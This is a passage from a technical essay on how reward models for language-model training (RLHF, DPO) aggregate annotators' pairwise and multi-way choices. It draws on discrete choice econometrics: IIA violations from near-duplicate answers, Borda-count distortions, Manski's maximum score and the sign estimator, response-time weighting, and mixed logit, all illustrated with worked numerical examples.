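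In effect, the logit compares how often people pick a type of message with how often it appears on the screen. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, 60 per cent of people prefer one type and 40 per cent prefer the other, and the starting model writes the popular type 80 per cent of the time. When a screen shows two messages of different types, the popular type gets 60 per cent of the picks from half the screen, so the logit rates it higher. But on screens of four that contain both types, an average of 66 per cent of the messages are the popular type, so 60 per cent of the picks makes it look worse than the other. With enough of this data, both RLHF and DPO end up producing almost only the unpopular type. The failure occurs because the starting model already favours the popular type, which leaves popular messages competing with each other for picks.

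Xu and colleagues then trained a real reward model, based on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, about 70 per cent of whom chose an informative answer. After training on 800 pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of tests. After training on 800 sets with one concise answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50 per cent and it tended to score the concise answers higher. This is the error the arithmetic predicts, although the published results cover only one prompt and simulated annotators.

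Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer might split each larger query into pairs, which they expect could be more robust. Splitting does not help if she knows only which answer won. In the sleep example, pairing each winner with each loser gives the short answer 80 wins over long answers for every 60 losses to them, which produces the same wrong gap of 0.29. Full rankings fix this example because everyone who wants detail ranks both long answers above the short one.

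Rankings have another advantage over winners. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) proves that recovering the order of a set of items is intrinsically harder from winners alone, because the number of choices required depends on how often the least successful item wins. The proof is for a model with independent noise, so it does not cover near-copies.

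Some training methods, such as inclusive learning, go wrong even with pairs. Inclusive learning treats the log of an answer's probability as its reward. Suppose there are 10 ways to phrase an idea that 60 per cent of people prefer and 100 ways to phrase its rival. To match people's choices, each phrasing of the popular idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the rival. The language model then expresses the popular idea only 15 times in 115, or 13 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long messages, since a long message usually has more equivalent wordings. DPO avoids this problem with pairs because it measures each answer's probability against the starting model's.

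### Duplicates in pairwise data

Duplicates can also distort a reward model trained on pairs if the pooled choices break the chain of odds. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) construct a population of three types of annotator in which 64 per cent prefer A to B, 64 per cent prefer B to C, and only 45 per cent prefer A to C. The chain would require 76 per cent to prefer A to C.

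When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their average win rates, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023. A wins 54 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 50, so A gets the highest reward. Suppose an exact copy of C is added. C is an easy opponent for B but a difficult one for A, so B's average rises to 55 per cent and A's falls to 51. B now gets the highest reward, though nobody's preferences have changed. If the chain held, the rewards could match every share exactly, and the copy would make no difference apart from a small effect of the penalty on large rewards.

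Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others. It places the answers in a space, such as an embedding space, and weights each answer by the fraction of the space closer to it than to any other answer. The weight of a comparison is the product of its two answers' weights. With answers at three corners of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third answer is added, the first two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24, and the copy and its original share the remaining 0.42.

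They prove that a sufficiently close copy then changes the rewards by an arbitrarily small amount. The proof assumes that every annotator's reward changes gradually across the space and that the data show the true share for every pair. The first assumption may not hold in practice, because two medical answers that differ only in the dose may have nearly the same embedding, though a doctor would value them very differently.

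To illustrate the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, adding near-copies shifted the highest average reward from descriptions about romance to those about art. With the weights, adding them barely changed the averages. Procaccia and colleagues caution that the example does not show how common the problem is, since ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so sharply by topic.

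### One person or the whole pool

A defender of the logit can reply that IIA may hold for each annotator and fail only when the developer pools them. The examples fit this reply well. In Procaccia and colleagues' population, each type of annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, give a simpler case, in which three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, so the pool's majorities go round in a circle even though each person is consistent. The people in Xu and colleagues' simulation each have a fixed favourite type, so they too behave like logit choosers with enormous reward gaps. (Pooling such people distorts the scores in other ways as well.)

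Choices pooled across annotators cannot reveal whether similar options break the logit model for individual annotators. McFadden and Train showed in 2000 that a mixture of logit choosers can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. The developer needs panel data, in which the same annotators choose repeatedly from both small and large sets.

Suppose an annotator picks the long answer over the short one 70 per cent of the time. Offered two long versions and one short, she would pick the short one 18 per cent of the time if IIA holds for her, and 30 per cent of the time if she treats the long versions as one option. Distinguishing between these two cases takes about 80 choices from her, even if the developer already knows her odds for pairs. With fewer choices from each annotator, the developer can add up the discrepancies across many people, as long as each person's choices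 are compared with that person's own record. The developer should also vary the prompts, or the annotators may repeat answers they remember.

The result probably depends on why a person's choices vary. If an annotator sometimes misreads an answer, her errors on different texts are independent, and IIA may be roughly right for her. If she sometimes wants detail and is sometimes in a hurry, both long versions become more or less appealing together, and IIA fails even for her alone. A developer who shows people several similar answers would then need a nested logit or a probit, even with a separate reward model for each annotator.

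## Estimating average utility when annotators disagree

Suppose every annotator follows the logit model exactly, but their preferences differ. A developer who needs one reward for all of them might aim for average utility, the mean of the utilities they each assign to an answer. (Whether that is the right target is a separate question about welfare.) A reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons estimates a different quantity, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove the difference.

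### What happens to strong feelings

Suppose 70 per cent of annotators like a response that opens with a joke and value it at +1, while the other 30 per cent find the joke insulting and value the response at −5. Everyone values a plain alternative at 0. The average utility of the response with the joke is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the plain alternative is better on average.

An annotator who likes the joke picks the response with probability σ(1), or 73.1 per cent. One who objects picks it with probability σ(−5), or 0.7 per cent. The response therefore wins

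0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 51.4 per cent

of its comparisons, and the fitted reward is the log-odds of that share, about +0.055. If the penalty strength *λ* is 0.1, RLHF then multiplies the response's odds against the alternative by 1.7. Training on average utility would have divided them by about 3,000.

If the objectors valued the response at −50 instead of −5, average utility would fall to −14.3. The response would still win 51.2 per cent of its comparisons, because the objectors already reject it almost every time at −5.

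The fitted gap is a weighted average of the annotators' own gaps, with weights that depend on how decided each person is. If *f* is the fitted gap, an annotator whose own gap is *g* has the weight

[σ(*g*) − σ(*f*)] / (*g* − *f*)

This follows because the best fit makes σ(*f*) equal to the average of σ(*g*) over annotators, so the average of weight × (*g* − *f*) is zero. The weight is the average slope of the logistic curve between *f* and *g*, which is close to 0.25 when both are near zero and very small when *g* is far from zero. In the example, someone who likes the joke has a weight of 0.23 and someone who objects has a weight of 0.10, so the objectors count as if they were 16 per cent of the population. If their *g* were −50, they would count as less than 2 per cent. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about reward models in general: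 the standard method can give weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

The distortion also arises in populations less lopsided than this one. Suppose every annotator puts a weight of 1 on accuracy, while half put a weight of 3 on humour and half put −1 on it, so the average weight on humour is also 1. The developer collects some pairs that differ only by one unit of accuracy and some that differ only by one unit of humour. Annotators choose the more accurate answer 73 per cent of the time and the funnier one 61 per cent of the time, so the fitted weights are 1.0 and 0.45. An answer that gives up one unit of accuracy for 1.5 units of humour raises average utility by 0.5 but lowers the fitted reward by 0.32. The angle between the vectors of true average weights and fitted weights is 21 degrees.

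### The Borda count

In the cloned-answer example, the fitted rewards ranked the answers by their average win rates. An answer's average win rate is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random rival drawn from whatever answers the developer shows people. Social choice theorists call this rate the Borda count, and elections have ranked candidates by it since the 18th century.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that answers with higher win rates get higher rewards when each answer has its own reward and the comparisons are unlimited. A small increase in one answer's reward changes the loss in proportion to the difference between that answer's predicted and actual win rates, so the two rates must be equal for every answer at the best fit. The predicted rate is σ(*r* − *r*′) averaged over the rivals'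 rewards *r*′. It increases with the answer's own reward *r*, so a higher win rate requires a higher reward.

The equality of predicted and actual win rates goes back to Zermelo, according to Halpern and colleagues. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the ranking result for RLHF and explained its implications when annotators disagree. The Borda count and average utility produce the same ranking if everyone has the same tastes, but they can differ when tastes vary.

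*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader. The last column shows the reward that best fits the choices, with the short summary's reward set to zero.

| Summary | Wants long | Wants short | Mildly prefers medium | Average utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
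| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.013 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility and the highest fitted reward. More generally, Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others dislike. Critics of the rule complain that this rewards blandness.

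But the fitted lead is only 0.013. With *λ* at 0.1, RLHF would raise the odds of a medium summary against a short one by only 14 per cent. Using average utility as the reward would have cut those odds to about a twenty-eighth of their original value. So the main damage here is that RLHF leaves the mediocre summaries roughly as common as they were.

Shirali and colleagues also show that a small change in the mix of answers being compared can alter the ranking. In their example, annotators are split equally between two types, A and B. Type A values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and type B values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. If the third answer makes up 2 per cent of the data and the other two share the rest equally, DPO ranks the second answer, which has the highest average utility, at the top. If the third answer makes up 4 per cent, DPO ranks the first answer at the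 top.

Shirali and colleagues also looked for such cases in real surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues split the respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned neither way, and used a logit-type model to infer each group's reward for each option from how often the group chose it. The Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was only the second or third favourite of every group. The option with the highest average reward was "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each option appeared as a rival changed the Borda winner.

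They chose this question as an illustration, so their count across all the surveys is more informative. Some change in the mix of rivals could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of the 1,519 questions, or 20 per cent, and the top option in 136. Respondents were also describing themselves rather than judging answers. An average "reward" for saying that one will not buy an electric car has no obvious meaning as welfare, so the surveys show how often rankings disagree among real patterns of opinion, but not how much anyone loses.

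### Two populations, one data set

No fitting method can recover average utility from the 51.4 per cent alone, because a population in which everybody values the response with the joke at +0.055 would produce the same share.

Shirali and colleagues prove in general that no method can learn the ranking of answers by average utility without information that links choices to the people who made them. Their proof assumes at least two answers, at least two types of annotator, and choice probabilities that change continuously with utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown the same impossibility for annotators who always choose the answer they value more, and Procaccia and colleagues had extended it to annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model.

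The proof allows each type of annotator to have any utilities, so a developer can avoid its conclusion by assuming more about them. Suppose that utility is proportional to how much joking a response contains, and that annotators compare the plain alternative with a response containing a tenth as much joking as before. The two groups value this milder response at +0.1 and −0.5, and it wins 48.1 per cent of its comparisons, so the fitted reward now has the right sign. This works because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so when utility gaps are small, the average win rate reflects the average gap. But an analyst needs about 2,600 judgements of this one pair to tell 48.1 per cent from an even split, and proportionality is a strong assumption about jokes. Jeremy Fox and three colleagues proved in 2012 that under linear utility, with features that vary continuously, anonymous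 choices determine the whole distribution of tastes, but their proof did not provide a practical way to estimate it.

### Counting majorities

Manski's maximum score method, from papers of 1975 and 1985, ignores how large a majority is and uses only which side it is on. Let *x* be the difference in features between answers A and B, and let *y* be +1 if the annotator chose A and −1 if she chose B. The estimate, in the form that *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives, is the set of weights *w* that maximizes

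sum over comparisons of *y* × sign(*w*·*x*)

These are the weights that predict the most choices correctly. Their scale is arbitrary, as in a logit, so the analyst fixes the length of *w* at 1 and estimates only its direction.

Manski's method assumes very little about the noise. *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming* (Horowitz and Lee, 2026) describes a version that fixes one quantile of the noise, usually the median, at zero. The noise can otherwise have any distribution and can depend on the features in an unknown way. When the median is zero, most people choose A exactly when *w*·*x* is positive.

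In the example with accuracy and humour, 52.3 per cent of annotators choose an answer with 1.5 units more humour over one with 1 unit more accuracy. The method therefore implies that the weight on humour is more than two-thirds of the weight on accuracy. When the choice is between 1 unit more humour and 1.5 units more accuracy, only 44.7 per cent choose the humour, so its weight must be less than 1.5 times the weight on accuracy. The true ratio of the humour weight to the accuracy weight is 1, and the pooled logit's estimate of 0.45 falls outside these bounds.

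To narrow the range, the analyst needs pairs closer to a tie, which take more judgements to distinguish from an even split. About 1,800 judgements are enough when the share is 52.3 per cent. With 1.1 units of humour against 1 of accuracy, the share is 50.9 per cent and the analyst needs about 12,000. Pairs that differ in only one feature, like those in the original data set, would have shown only that both weights are positive. More generally, when all the features take a limited number of values, the data usually leave a range of weights that fit equally well, as *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023) explains.

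Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved in 1990 that the error of the maximum score estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons. In an ordinary logit, it shrinks with the square root. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data instead of four. If candidate weights point in a direction that is wrong by a small angle *a*, they mispredict the majority only for pairs close to a tie, and the share of such pairs is proportional to *a*. The majorities on those pairs are also slim, with margins proportional to *a*. Over *n* comparisons, the true weights are therefore expected to predict about *na*² more choices correctly, while chance variation in that lead is about √(*na*). The lead exceeds the chance variation only when *a* is larger than about *n*^(−1/3).

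According to *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020), the estimate also does not follow a normal distribution in large samples. Joel Horowitz dealt with that in 1992 by replacing the abrupt sign function with a smooth curve, which also made the estimate converge faster, though still more slowly than a logit. The standard bootstrap, which gets error bars by resampling the data, fails for Manski's original estimator. *Optimal Linear Discriminators For The Discrete Choice Model In Growing Dimensions* (2019) reports that the original estimator's behaviour with large numbers of features was still mostly unknown. This matters for reward models, whose last layers have thousands of features.

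### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed a method of this kind for language models, called the sign estimator, in October 2025. They assume that tastes are symmetric around the average, meaning that an annotator's weights are as likely to differ from the average by a given amount in one direction as in the opposite direction.

Under that assumption, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Let *m* be the average utility gap between A and B, and take two mirror-image annotators with gaps of *m* + *e* and *m* − *e*. Their probabilities of choosing A add up to

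σ(*m* + *e*) + σ(*m* − *e*) = 1 + σ(*m* + *e*) − σ(*e* − *m*)

which is more than 1 exactly when *m* is positive. Each such pair of annotators therefore leans towards the better answer, and so does the population as a whole. The weights that predict the most choices then point in the direction of the average weights.

When utility is linear, the sign estimator maximizes the same quantity as Manski's estimator. Manski's condition is weaker, because symmetric tastes with logistic noise always leave the median at zero. Aouad and his co-authors add the interpretation of the weights as average tastes, a guarantee for finite samples, and a way to train a neural network on this objective. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so they replace the sign with a smooth curve that they gradually steepen during training, much as Horowitz smoothed maximum score. Their guarantee has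 the cube-root rate that Kim and Pollard had found, and it weakens as the number of features grows.

The October 2025 version cites Train's textbook and the 2012 proof by Fox and colleagues, but not Manski. This omission supports the charge of neglect better than the early RLHF papers do, because econometricians had studied the properties of this particular estimator for decades. However, the neglect is of one line of work rather than the whole field.

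The sign estimator gives the wrong answer for the response with the joke. Most choices favour that response, so the estimator, like the pooled logit, ranks it above the plain alternative. Tastes in that population are not symmetric, because the minority objects far more strongly than the majority approves. This pattern seems likely wherever an answer amuses most people and offends a few. The symmetry assumption is more plausible for features on which tastes spread out evenly, such as length or formality.

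Many developers already count majorities in a cruder way. Halpern and colleagues report that prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model and treat disagreement among annotators as noise. This ranks answers by the number of rivals they beat in a majority vote, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule. If tastes are symmetric and enough annotators judge each pair, this ranking also matches the ranking by average utility, although the developers adopted the practice to clean the data.

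To test the sign estimator, Aouad and his co-authors used 200 "digital twins", simulated people that other researchers had built from real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions each. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, used a summary of each twin's answers to estimate the probability that this person would prefer one chatbot response to another, for 43,834 pairs from a data set that Anthropic collected. The researchers then fitted each twin's probabilities with a weighted sum of 2,880 features from another language model. They treated the average of those 200 sets of weights as the truth and used the individual sets to simulate choices.

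| With 200,000 comparisons | Angle from true average weights | Pairs where the estimate disagrees with average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 63° | 12–13% |
| Sign estimator | 41° | 8% |

An angle of 41 degrees is still a large error. If feature differences pointed equally in all directions, the two sets of weights would disagree on 23 per cent of pairs. The actual figure of 8 per cent suggests that chatbot answers mostly differ in ways that both sets of weights score similarly, so the two measures could diverge more on a different set of prompts.

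They also tried an algorithm that sorts annotators into groups and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each. With two groups it improved on the standard method, but it got worse with three or five. The sign estimator beat it every time without using information about who made which choice. Each simulated annotator in this data set made only five choices, so the algorithm had little data for sorting them into groups.

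No person chose between these answers. Digital twins had previously predicted people's answers to unseen survey questions with about 88 per cent accuracy, but answering such questions has little in common with comparing two chatbot answers. The probabilities for two randomly chosen twins differed by only 10 percentage points on average, and real annotators may disagree more. The sign estimator's advantage grew when the researchers exaggerated the differences between the twins, but this cannot show whether real tastes are lopsided.

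The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning adds tests on real human feedback. According to its summary, the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several methods that model groups. These results are useful evidence about prediction, but they cannot directly confirm that the estimator recovers average utility, which ordinary feedback data do not reveal.

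### Two choices by the same person

Instead of assuming symmetry, a developer can record which choices came from the same annotator. Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct DPO. They start from an approximation for the share of people who prefer A to B:

share ≈ σ(*m*) + ½ σ″(*m*) × variance of the gaps

Here *m* is the average gap, the variance measures how much the gap differs between people, and σ″ is the curvature of the logistic curve. The curvature has the opposite sign to *m*, so disagreement pulls the share towards 50 per cent. DPO in effect sets the variance to zero.

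The variance cannot be estimated from anonymous choices either, as Shirali and colleagues also prove for most practical kinds of estimator, but it can be estimated from pairs of choices by the same annotator. Suppose that each annotator judged the response with the joke twice, with independent noise each time. If everybody had the same tastes, 26.4 per cent would pick it both times, which is the square of 51.4 per cent. In the mixed population 37.4 per cent would, because the people who like the joke tend to pick it again. The difference of 11 percentage points is the variance of the choice probabilities, and dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve at *m* gives an approximate variance for the gaps.

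In practice, each annotator can label two different pairs instead of judging the same pair twice. The developer trains a second model to predict how likely each combination of the two labels is, then uses it to estimate those probabilities for the case where the two pairs are identical. The extra data are cheap to collect, but the estimate relies on the model generalizing to a case that may never appear in the data.

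The correction is also only approximate. If the two groups felt half as strongly about the joke, valuing the response at +0.5 and −2.5, the average would be −0.4. The ordinary fit gives −0.17 and the corrected one about −0.22, which is only slightly closer. At the original strengths, the corrected equation still has a solution at about +0.10, close to the ordinary estimate, so training could easily converge to an estimate with the wrong sign. The method estimates strength of feeling from differences in choice probabilities, which level off as preferences become strong.

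Shirali and colleagues tested the correction on an artificial problem with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three types of annotator. DPO favoured a compromise, although responses on either side of it had higher average utility. The corrected version moved towards those responses, and it came closer when the researchers made the correction stronger than the theory recommends. That fits the arithmetic above, in which the recommended correction is much too weak. They did not test the correction on a language model.

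With much more information the average can be recovered exactly. Suppose that a panel containing one annotator of every type judges each pair, and that each follows the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that all of them choose A, as opposed to all choosing B, are the product of their individual odds, which is

exp(sum of their gaps)

A developer can therefore keep only the unanimous verdicts and fit a logit to them, with each gap multiplied by the size of the panel. In a panel of ten where seven like the joke and three object, the sum is 7 − 15 = −8, and dividing by ten gives the correct average of −0.8. But fewer than one panel in 9,000 would be unanimous about this response, so the developer would discard almost all of the annotators' work.

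Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the language model directly, as DPO does, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of annotator, any such method guaranteed to find the best policy must discard every comparison on which the panel disagreed. They tested the unanimous-verdict method with Meta's open-weight language model Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained on unanimous labels matched average utility on 93.9 per cent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 per cent for ordinary training. For DPO, the figures were 71.7 and 67.4 per cent. They obtained unanimous labels by redrawing the simulated annotators' choices until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

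The developer can avoid the waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the models' scores, relabelling the comparisons with the averages and training on the new labels. This requires enough data to fit each type's model. Choices among three answers also link several judgements by one person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that such three-way data are necessary when the developer cannot observe how annotators differ.

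### How long people take to choose

People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. Response times might therefore show how strongly the objectors feel after their choices have stopped doing so. Psychologists describe the relationship with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold *b* in favour of one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at an average speed *v*, which represents the difference in utility. The model gives

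P(A preferred to B) = σ(2*bv*)

average time = *b* × tanh(*bv*) / *v*

The choice probabilities are the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. With *b* at 1, the people who like the joke have a *v* of 0.5 and take 0.92 units of time on average, while the objectors have a *v* of −2.5 and take 0.39.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this model to learn rewards from fewer comparisons. If choices are coded as +1 and −1 and the threshold is 1, the formulas imply that *v* equals the average choice divided by the average time. Response times thus make lopsided comparisons, which are nearly useless in an ordinary logit, informative about the size of a gap. But the paper assumes that everybody has the same reward function. In the mixed population, the average choice is 0.0275 and the average time is 0.77, so the formula gives a *v* of +0.04 when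 the true average is −0.4.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem by giving each choice a weight that depends on its response time. They derive the only smooth weighting for which a person's expected weighted choice equals their *v*. Averaging the weighted choices over a population then gives the average *v*, whatever the distribution of tastes and even if each anonymous person chooses only once. With a threshold of 1, a choice has a weight of 3.0 if it takes a quarter of a unit of time, 1.0 if it takes half a unit, and 0.16 if it takes a full unit. The objectors' quick rejections therefore count for more than the slower approvals. This does not contradict the impossibility result, which covers data containing only choices.

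The analyst also has to estimate the threshold, and does so from the fastest responses. For large values of *k*,

*b* ≈ −log(average of exp(−*k* × time)) / √(2*k*)

because slow responses contribute almost nothing to that average. Echenique and colleagues prove that the combined method finds the average eventually, and they extend it to utility that is linear in an answer's features by running an ordinary regression on the weighted choices. In their simulations, the error of the pooled Bradley–Terry estimate stopped falling once the sample was large, while the error of the new method kept shrinking. They concede that the estimate of the threshold converges slowly.

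Their test with real people used data from an existing experiment in which 98 participants chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one after a delay of one day to a year. The researchers fitted a separate logit to each participant and averaged the 98 sets of weights to get a target. They then tried to recover the target from samples of up to 5,000 of the 13,793 choices, without identifying who made them. At the largest sample size, the method using response times had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target (an error of about 4 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the pooled logit (about 6.5 degrees). The improvement is consistent, but the choices had only two features, and the pooled logit was already nearly right.

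Comparing two long chatbot answers is a harder case because an annotator may spend most of her time reading, and the model covers only the time she spends deciding. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time not spent deciding as a constant for pictures, but that for language it may depend on the text. Errors in subtracting this time matter because the weights change steeply with the measured decision time. If a quick decision took 0.25 units of time and another 0.25 units of reading time are left in, its weight falls from 3.0 to 1.0, and a strong objection looks like a mild one.

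The method of Echenique and colleagues also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a careful annotator who checks her answer looks nearly indifferent, and one who clicks without reading seems to have a strong preference. The careless clicks may cancel out if they fall on A and B equally often, but not if they tend to fall on the longer answer or the one on the left.

Standard preference data sets for language models do not include response times, as Echenique and colleagues point out, so nobody can yet measure how serious these problems are for reward models. A developer who starts recording response times could also store annotator identifiers, and then check the anonymous estimate against an average of individual models, as the researchers did with the choices about money.

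## Letting tastes vary continuously with mixed logit

The methods so far estimate only average utility, while a mixed logit estimates the distribution of tastes behind it. Each person's choices follow a logit with her own weights. These weights vary across the population according to a distribution such as the normal, and the analyst estimates its mean and spread from the choices.

### A logit averaged over tastes

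Let *L*(*i*; *β*) be the conditional logit probability that a person with taste weights *β* picks option *i*, and let *g*(*β*) be the density of those weights in the population. The share of people who pick *i* is then

P(*i*) = ∫ *L*(*i*; *β*) *g*(*β*) d*β*

McFadden and Train (2000) use this definition in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (MNL stands for multinomial logit). They allow *g* to be read either as a description of real differences in taste or simply as a flexible way of matching choice shares. If *g* puts all its probability on a few points, the model is a latent class model.

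In an earlier example, half the annotators put a weight of 3 on humour and half put −1. A continuous version of that population has normally distributed weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so about 31 per cent of annotators dislike humour. An answer with one more unit of humour than its rival wins 64.8 per cent of comparisons. A pooled logit fitted to that share would give everyone a weight of 0.61.

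McFadden and Train credit mixed logit to Boyd and Mellman (1980) and Cardell and Dunbar (1980). In *The Mixed Logit Model*, Hensher and Greene (2002) called it the most promising choice model then available and noted that researchers were increasingly using it.

### Estimation by random draws

When tastes are normally distributed, the integral has no closed form, so economists approximate it by simulation. They choose trial values for the mean and standard deviation, draw taste weights from the resulting distribution, compute the logit probability of the recorded choice under each draw, and average these probabilities. They then sum the logarithms of the averages over the data and adjust the trial values to maximize the sum.

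Suppose the trial mean is 1, the trial standard deviation is 2, and two draws from a standard normal distribution are −0.8 and 0.6. The humour weights are then 1 + 2 × (−0.8) = −0.6 and 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2. For an annotator who picked the answer with one more unit of humour, the logit probabilities are 0.354 and 0.900. Their average is 0.627, while the exact average over the whole distribution is 0.648. When the analyst tries a mean of 1.2, she reuses −0.8 and 0.6, which gives weights of −0.4 and 2.4 and an average of 0.659. If she took fresh draws at every step, she could not tell whether an improvement in fit came from the new parameters or the new draws.

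The simulated probability is right on average, but its logarithm is on average slightly too low, because underestimating the probability lowers the logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. With 16 draws, the log-probability of this one choice is too low by about 0.007 on average. The error is larger for a long sequence of choices, so analysts typically use hundreds of draws.

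### What repeated choices add

A person takes her tastes with her from one choice to the next, while the Gumbel noise is new each time. If one annotator makes several choices, the analyst therefore multiplies the logits for all of them before averaging over tastes:

P(all her choices) = ∫ *L*(first choice; *β*) × *L*(second choice; *β*) × … × *g*(*β*) d*β*

Suppose an annotator picks the funnier answer in two pairs, each with a one-unit gap in funniness. The probability of both choices is 0.354² = 0.126 under the first draw and 0.900² = 0.810 under the second, which average 0.468. Averaging the probabilities before multiplying gives 0.393, which would be right only if a different person made each choice.

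As with the repeated judgements of the response with the joke, this difference separates taste from noise. These are the exact shares for the normal population and for one in which everybody has a weight of 0.61:

| Choices in two pairs | Tastes vary, % | Everyone alike, % |
|---|---|---|
| Funnier answer both times | 50.7 | 42.0 |
| One of each | 28.1 | 45.6 |
| Plainer answer both times | 21.2 | 12.4 |

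The funnier answer wins 64.8 per cent of comparisons in both populations. About 50 annotators judging two such pairs each would usually be enough to tell the populations apart.

Anonymous choices give weaker evidence that tastes vary. An answer with three more units of humour than its rival wins 86 per cent of comparisons if everyone gives humour a weight of 0.61, but only 68 per cent if tastes vary, because people who dislike humour tend to choose the other answer. The 68 per cent would also fit equally well if everyone had the same tastes and the link function levelled off early. Repeated choices by the same people rule out this explanation, because if tastes were identical and noise independent, one person's choices would resemble each other no more than two strangers' choices do, whatever the link function.

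Revelt and Train (1998), in *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, used this form of the model for households choosing appliances under programmes that offered rebates or loans for efficient ones. Their earlier work on refrigerators, *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment*, shows what the estimates were for. After fitting the taste distribution, they simulated customers' choices under loans that nobody had yet offered, and predicted that interest-free loans would be a cheaper way than rebates for an electricity company to sell efficient models. (In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* they went on to infer each customer's own tastes.)

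Some preference data sets now keep the necessary records. PRISM, a collection of conversations with some 1,500 people in 75 countries, links each participant to several conversations. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such records let researchers estimate how stable each person's preferences are and how much people differ. But a lasting difference between annotators isn't necessarily a difference in values. An annotator might always favour the answer on the left, or always mistake length for effort, and a mixed logit would count that habit as taste unless the analyst models it separately.

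### What the approximation theorem promises

The claim that mixed logit can represent any random utility model comes from a theorem by McFadden and Train. The theorem assumes that utility is a bounded, continuous function of an option's recorded and unrecorded attributes and a person's recorded and unrecorded characteristics. It also assumes that the recorded variables lie within closed, bounded ranges and that the unrecorded ones vary continuously with them. Each choice set must contain distinct options, up to some fixed number, and ties must have zero probability. Under these assumptions, for any positive tolerance, some mixed logit gives choice probabilities within that tolerance of the true ones for every kind of person and every choice set.

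The proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial in the recorded variables, with random coefficients that stand in for the unrecorded ones. It then adds a little Gumbel noise to each option's utility. Because ties almost never happen, noise on a small enough scale hardly ever changes which option is best. Dividing the utilities by the scale of the noise gives a mixed logit, often with very large coefficients.

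The red and blue buses illustrate this if each commuter has a random taste for buses, with a mean of zero, so that half of them drive when only red buses run. If everyone's taste is zero, adding blue buses reduces the drivers' share to 33 per cent, as in the ordinary logit. If tastes have a standard deviation of 2, the share falls only to 40 per cent, and with a standard deviation of 10 it falls to 47 per cent, close to the correct 50.

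The theorem assumes the analyst can build whatever functions of the attributes she needs, so its guarantee doesn't extend to a mixed logit with random weights on length and humour alone. It also doesn't cover copies that get ever closer to each other, because McFadden and Train exclude options that become indistinguishable in the limit.

They point out two further limitations. The theorem does not specify how many terms to include or which distribution to use, although simulation studies had found that fairly simple specifications often captured complicated differences in taste. It also proves that a good approximation exists, but not that data would identify it, and the likelihood may even keep rising as the coefficients grow without limit. The theorem deals only with true probabilities, so it does not show how many comparisons a developer needs.

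### When choices determine the distribution

*The random coefficients logit model is identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves that choices determine the distribution of tastes, without any assumption about its shape, if utility is linear in the features and the noise is Gumbel. The features have to vary continuously, but only over a small range. Related proofs had needed a feature with an enormous range, such as a price that could rise high enough to deter any buyer.

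A series expansion makes it plausible that small differences are enough. Suppose one answer has *x* units of humour and two rivals have none. The share who pick the funny one is

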